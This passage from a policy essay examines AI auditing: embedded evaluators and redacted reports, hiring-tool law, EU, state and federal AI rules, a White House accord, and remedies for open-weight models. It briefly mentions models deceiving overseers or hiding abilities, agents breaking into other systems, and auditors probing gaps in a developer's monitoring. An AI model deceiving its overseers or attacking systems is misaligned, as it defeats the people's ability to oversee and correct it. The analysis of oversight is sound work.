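The second is Transluce's agreement not to publish results about internal-only models, which are one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. If Transluce found that one of these models deceived its overseers, it could tell OpenAI but not the public. Its complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take disputes there. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management and could act if a report showed a problem, but it is still part of the organisation being evaluated.

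OpenAI also approves which Transluce staff take part, though it pays neither Transluce nor its employees. The principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly give software companies time to fix flaws too, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The delay needs a deadline, or a company could postpone an embarrassing report by making fixes slowly.

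### A report with its evidence removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had deep access but could not publish everything it learned. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had announced three weeks earlier for METR's embedded team, which covered only narrow categories. METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could speed up other developers.

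METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what they are missing. But they can't check METR's judgement, which mattered here because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine that evidence.

According to NPR, the report still raised concern about how close leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and some people in the field called for new regulation. An outsider could not have produced the report's evidence by querying a public chatbot.

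### Deep access with cuts or shallow access without

A simple calculation shows what a developer's control over publication costs. Suppose a serious fault exists with probability *p*, the auditor finds it with probability *d* if it exists, and the finding reaches the public with probability *r*. Leaving aside false alarms, the chance that a fault exists after a clean report is

*p*(1 − *dr*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *dr*) + 1 − *p*]

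Suppose the chance of a fault before the audit, *p*, is 20 per cent. If a deep audit finds 80 per cent of faults and all its findings are published, a clean report lowers that chance to about 5 per cent. If the developer quietly removes half the bad findings, a clean report lowers it only to 13 per cent. If a shallow audit finds 30 per cent of faults and all its findings are published, a clean report lowers it to 15 per cent. With these invented figures, the deep audit remains more informative until the developer suppresses more than 62.5 per cent of the bad findings.

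The calculation gives the best argument for deep access, because the freedom to publish doesn't help if nobody has found the problem. It also shows why evaluators value the right to say when a developer has cut something important from their report. Readers who know about the cut won't mistake the report for one that found no problems. For example, Jurkovic and colleagues were able to warn that examples withheld from the public version of Anthropic's risk report made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested, which gave readers reason to trust the company's account a little less even without seeing the examples.

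The best argument for shallow access with free publication is that other people can check the findings. Anyone could rerun the name-swap test or the election questions and find the auditor's mistakes. Raji and Buolamwini could return to the face classifiers and measure whether the companies had improved them. They needed no invitation from the companies, so they didn't risk losing one by publishing a harsh result. A freely published report also reaches many forums at once, in Bovens's terms, including courts, journalists and rival experts. With a redacted report, all of them have to trust the evaluator, whom the developer chose.

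For a hiring tool or a consumer chatbot, an uncut report based on outside testing usually serves accountability better, because outsiders can observe the harm directly. For a model that a developer uses only internally, public tests may find nothing, so deep access is worth having even if the published report is cut. But outsiders can use a cut report to hold the developer to account only if one of them sees the full version and has the power to act on it. Under OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce, the full version goes only to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's own board.

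Different kinds of audit can coexist. The open letter's signatories want embedded evaluation to add to public transparency and wider access for independent researchers, not replace them. A developer can show a few evaluators confidential information and still let everyone else test its products and publish what they find, as long as the evaluators' contracts don't also restrict what those evaluators can say about the public versions.

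## What the law requires and what follows from a finding

A regulator can read an auditor's full report and force the company to respond, but many audits never reach anyone with that power. *AI Auditing* (2024), by Birhane, Steed and colleagues, surveys audits by academics, journalists, civil society groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies, and finds that only some of the audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted. A survey like this misses faults that companies fixed quietly, but it raises the possibility that the consequences of a finding matter more than how much access the auditor had.

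A rough calculation shows when that would be true. Suppose a law covers a large number of faulty systems. The share that companies end up correcting is

corrected = *a* × *d* × *c*

where *a* is the share of the systems that anyone audits, *d* is the share of faults those audits find, and *c* is the share of findings that lead to a correction. If *a* is 10 per cent, *d* is 40 per cent and *c* is 50 per cent, companies correct 2 per cent of the faulty systems. Perfect access, which would raise *d* to 100 per cent, increases that to 5 per cent. Auditing every system by the old method increases it to 20 per cent. But if a fault is so well hidden that *d* is close to zero, enforcement can't make up for it.

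### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is a good test case because it requires very little access to the tool and others have checked what employers did. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, comparing each group with the one the tool selects most often. The audit doesn't cover age or disability. The auditor needs only the applicants' demographic details and the tool's results. These data normally come from real use of the tool, sometimes by several employers, but the auditor can use test data if there aren't enough real records.

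If a tool only gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 30 scorers, and 20 are men and 10 are women, women are half as likely as men to get an interview.

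The law also sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although the published figure might help someone sue under ordinary discrimination law. The city can fine an employer for skipping the audit or failing to notify applicants, but not for a bad result. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unaudited use counts as a separate violation. A full year of unaudited use could therefore cost an employer up to $546,500, which would be a deterrent if employers expected the city to collect it.

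For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers' websites for the audit reports and applicant notices that New York City requires from employers using automated hiring tools. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because some may not use such tools and the law leaves employers to judge whether theirs is covered. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides a conclusion reached in another way. An employer can therefore decide that its tool isn't covered because its recruiters have the final say, and publish nothing.

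Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above the regulators' warning level of 0.8. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain these high ratios too. An employer with a bad result has a reason to conclude that its tool falls outside the law. The published ratios therefore can't be used to judge how fair hiring tools are in general.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforces the law. The responsible department had received only two complaints since enforcement began in July 2023. Comptroller staff tested the city's helpline, and three-quarters of their calls about these tools didn't reach the right place. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies it examined, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

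Access to the tools' weights would not have helped with any of these problems. The city didn't know which employers used the tools, and applicants who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain. A public register of tools and some unannounced inspections would probably achieve more than a deeper audit of the few tools whose owners volunteer them. For hiring tools, the evidence supports putting enforcement ahead of access. The law is weak both because there are too few fines and because it attaches no consequence to a finding of bias.

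### European powers to look inside

The European Union's Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines, and places the heaviest duties on those that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU. These services have to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can demand relevant data, enter the company's premises and question its staff. Cen and Alur note that the same auditor can't serve for more than ten consecutive years, a limit meant to keep auditors from becoming too familiar with the company.

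If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, it has to include recommendations. These aren't binding, but the platform has a month to report what it has done about them or justify doing something else. The European Commission can go further by demanding explanations of a platform's algorithms and inspecting its offices. According to Cen and Alur, the Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, plus up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

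The European Commission imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025. It fined the social network X €120 million, partly because X had obstructed researchers' access to public data. Access requirements therefore need penalties behind them, because a company may withhold access if it faces no penalty for refusing.

The EU's AI Act applies more directly to language models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models, which includes evaluating a model or appointing independent experts to do so. It can order an evaluation when it can't tell from a company's documents whether the company complies, or when it needs to investigate a Europe-wide risk. It can request access through a programming interface or other appropriate technical means, including source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per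 cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The provision's wording is broad but vague. Source code doesn't contain the rule a model has learned, and the provision doesn't mention weights, activations or permission to fine-tune a copy. "Other appropriate technical means" probably covers all three, but a company could dispute what is appropriate, which would take time.

The act is more explicit about weights in its rules for high-risk systems, which include hiring tools. An outside body that has to certify such a system can examine the trained model and its relevant parameters, but only after all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. This is close to Cen and Alur's view that auditors should start from outside and get more access when a question requires it. The rule will rarely affect makers of hiring tools, though, because the act generally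 lets them assess their own products.

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that adds some detail to the act's requirements for the most capable general-purpose models. Its signatories agree to give evaluation teams adequate access, which can include activations, gradients, output probabilities, the model's written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. But they provide these only "as appropriate". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the act.

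If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can require the company to comply with the act, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. None of these powers prescribes a change to particular weights. The act comes closest to requiring a direct control where it says that people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it, for instance with a stop button, but this doesn't change what the model has learned.

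### California and New York State

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers of the most advanced models have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model. The report must include how much they used outside evaluators, though the law doesn't require them to use any. The state receives reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, but it has no general right under the law to inspect a model. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

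The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in California's reporting requirement. Goyal and colleagues note that the attack didn't trigger a mandatory report because SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk.

New York State's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles SB 53, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law requires an outside audit or gives anyone access to a model's internals.

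Both laws allow penalties for a company that breaks its own published framework, but an outsider who sees only the company's account will struggle to show that it did. METR found the gaps in Anthropic's monitoring by attacking the system from inside, and a state official who read only published documents could not have found them. The probability of detection, *d*, is low here, and a larger fine wouldn't raise it.

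### The federal FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would give overseers much more, but it is still only a bill. Six members from both parties introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's record of the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one of the six, Suhas Subramanyam, hoped for a committee vote in September and, after the Hugging Face attack, wanted to add rules on containing models. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor. In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit duties as proposals.

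The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would create two kinds of outside check:

| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
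| Question | Did the company follow its own framework? | Are its framework, monitoring and repairs good enough? |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Who can do it | A competent third party with no financial interest in the company | An organisation with a government licence |

The difference in the second row matters most because a company could pass the compliance audit by faithfully following a weak framework, while a verifier would have to say that the framework was inadequate. Verification also covers models that a company uses only internally.

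In both cases the outsiders would get timely access to the materials, records, staff and systems they reasonably need. The company could make them work on its premises and, at least in the compliance audit, forbid them to take notes. The bill doesn't name activations, gradients or fine-tuning, but an evaluator could argue that fine-tuning is "reasonably necessary" to test for hidden abilities. A company that wrongly refused a verifier access could be fined up to $1 million a day. A verifier would have to describe any serious limits on its access in its report.

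A finding would start a fixed sequence:

1. The verifier sends its report, with any corrections it recommends, to the government and the company at the same time.
2. The company has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or plans to do.
3. The verifier has seven days to judge whether that is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the company sends the government its response, including the verifier's judgement, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

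This would solve much of the problem with today's voluntary agreements, in which the company can be the only body with both the full findings and the power to act on them. The government could see the unredacted report and review any redaction that it or a state attorney general thought too broad. The public would still depend on the redacted version, because the bill exempts the rest from freedom of information requests.

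It would also change the verifier's incentives. The company would still choose and pay its verifier, which might make the verifier lenient. But the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the company failed to make. A verifier that kept quiet would therefore put its business at risk. The bill protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of losing the licence would have to be the main deterrent to leniency.

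The bill has other weaknesses. It doesn't directly penalise a company for rejecting a recommended correction, and it leaves the question of when corrections become compulsory to later regulations. Officials could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, so a developer that trained an equally dangerous model with less computing power could fall outside the law. The duty to hire a verifier would begin only a year after the government had licensed one with spare capacity, so a shortage of qualified people would delay it.

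The bill defines a reportable incident more broadly than California does. It includes any loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face attack might well have qualified. In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in these areas. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the sponsors, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of such state laws. It also says that states could still regulate businesses that use AI, so New York City's hiring law would probably survive.

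### The White House accord

While the bill waited, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed a voluntary agreement with the president, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks them, and an independent board committee oversees the results and makes sure problems get fixed.

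On paper this is a sensible design. It covers the company as well as the model, and it includes controls to stop models from breaking into other systems, which The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) links to the recent attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed the following, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

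| By | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle their own standards, which the auditors will check. The last commitment, to hold the meeting, is weaker than the others, since the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that the companies "will aim" to do so. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

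The accord doesn't specify what auditors can see, so a company could meet the December deadline by hiring either a team with access to weights, logs and staff or a firm that reads its policies and interviews two managers. The accord also doesn't define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, and that an auditor who helped design a company's controls shouldn't judge them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and she would benefit if the government accepted her suggestion of minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation. But the gap she describes is real. Accreditation would help only if the accredited firms had both people who could test a model and people who could review paperwork.

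The accord carries no penalties. According to Mascellino, President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord states that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Until then, a company that hires a weak auditor, or ignores a good one, mainly risks its reputation. A false public claim about an audit might be illegal, however, because US consumer protection law already forbids deceptive claims by businesses.

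### Compelling a remedy without editing the weights

None of these laws, nor the bill or the accord, requires that an overseer be able to change a model's parameters. Some let a regulator demand a correction, and others only penalise a company for failing to audit or report. Regulators have already obtained substantial changes to AI systems without being able to change parameters themselves.

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it about a month later, after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. The authority stated what had to change and left the engineering to OpenAI. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made the photo app company Everalbum delete the facial recognition models it had built from users'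 photos without proper consent. In 2023, the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, after the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

Deleting a model or banning its use is crude, but a regulator can verify either more easily than an edit to the model. If Everalbum had offered to remove only the influence of certain photos, somebody would have had to check that the removal had worked.

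A regulator can also let a company keep its system if the company proves the fault is gone, which shifts the burden of proof to the company. Suppose a city with the necessary powers finds that the CV-screening tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, an impact ratio of 0.75. It could order the employer to stop relying on the tool until the ratio is above 0.8. The developer might retrain the model, drop an input or change the cut-off score. If the repaired tool still selects 40 per cent of men but now selects 38 per cent of women, its ratio is 0.95. A test with about 850 applicants from each group would then have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the ratio exceeds 0.8, at the 5 per cent significance level used earlier. The regulator should choose the applicants and keep them secret until the test, so that nobody can tune the tool to them.

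For more dangerous models, a regulator may need to act before anyone understands the fault. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could apply to the whole model, or only to certain users, certain purposes or use without certain safeguards. If a correction would remove the risk, the order would have to describe it, but the Secretary could issue the order without knowing of one.

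According to Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. The time limits and the hearing protect companies from a regulator acting on a hunch, but they also mean that the Secretary needs evidence strong enough to defend repeatedly within months. An outside test could supply that evidence if the model openly did something dangerous. If the concern was that the model had a hidden ability or tended to deceive its overseers, the Secretary would probably need evidence from fine-tuning, internal logs or the training records.

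Consequences therefore matter more than access for hiring tools, whose faults are easy to measure from outside and whose owners mostly escape scrutiny. Access matters at least as much for a model that only its developer can use, because even a regulator with the power to stop everything may never learn of a reason to act.

### Models that anyone can download

Orders to a developer work because the developer controls the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control. A regulator can make the developer remove the files from its website, but can't retrieve the copies that other people have already downloaded, modified and passed on.

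Under the FRONTIER Act, an order would cover versions of the model that anyone had made by fine-tuning it or otherwise changing its weights, unless the order provided otherwise. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with them. It would not clearly bind a stranger who had already downloaded the model and ran it alone. The AI Act's recall power has the same practical limit, since nobody can recall a file from a private computer in another country.

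Editing the weights would not solve this either. A developer could publish a corrected version, but people who preferred the old one could keep it.

Regulators have two better options. The first is to examine the model before its release, when an order can still prevent the harm. The tests should include fine-tuning the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing a model's weights could require a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and the developer would have to publish the results no later than the release.

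The other option is to regulate the businesses that use or host the model. An employer that builds a CV-screening tool on a downloaded model still has to obey Local Law 144 and can still be sued for discrimination. A hosting company can remove a dangerous version, and a cloud provider can stop running it for customers. This works for businesses that regulators can identify and locate. It offers little protection against a criminal with a private copy, whom the police would have to find and stop.
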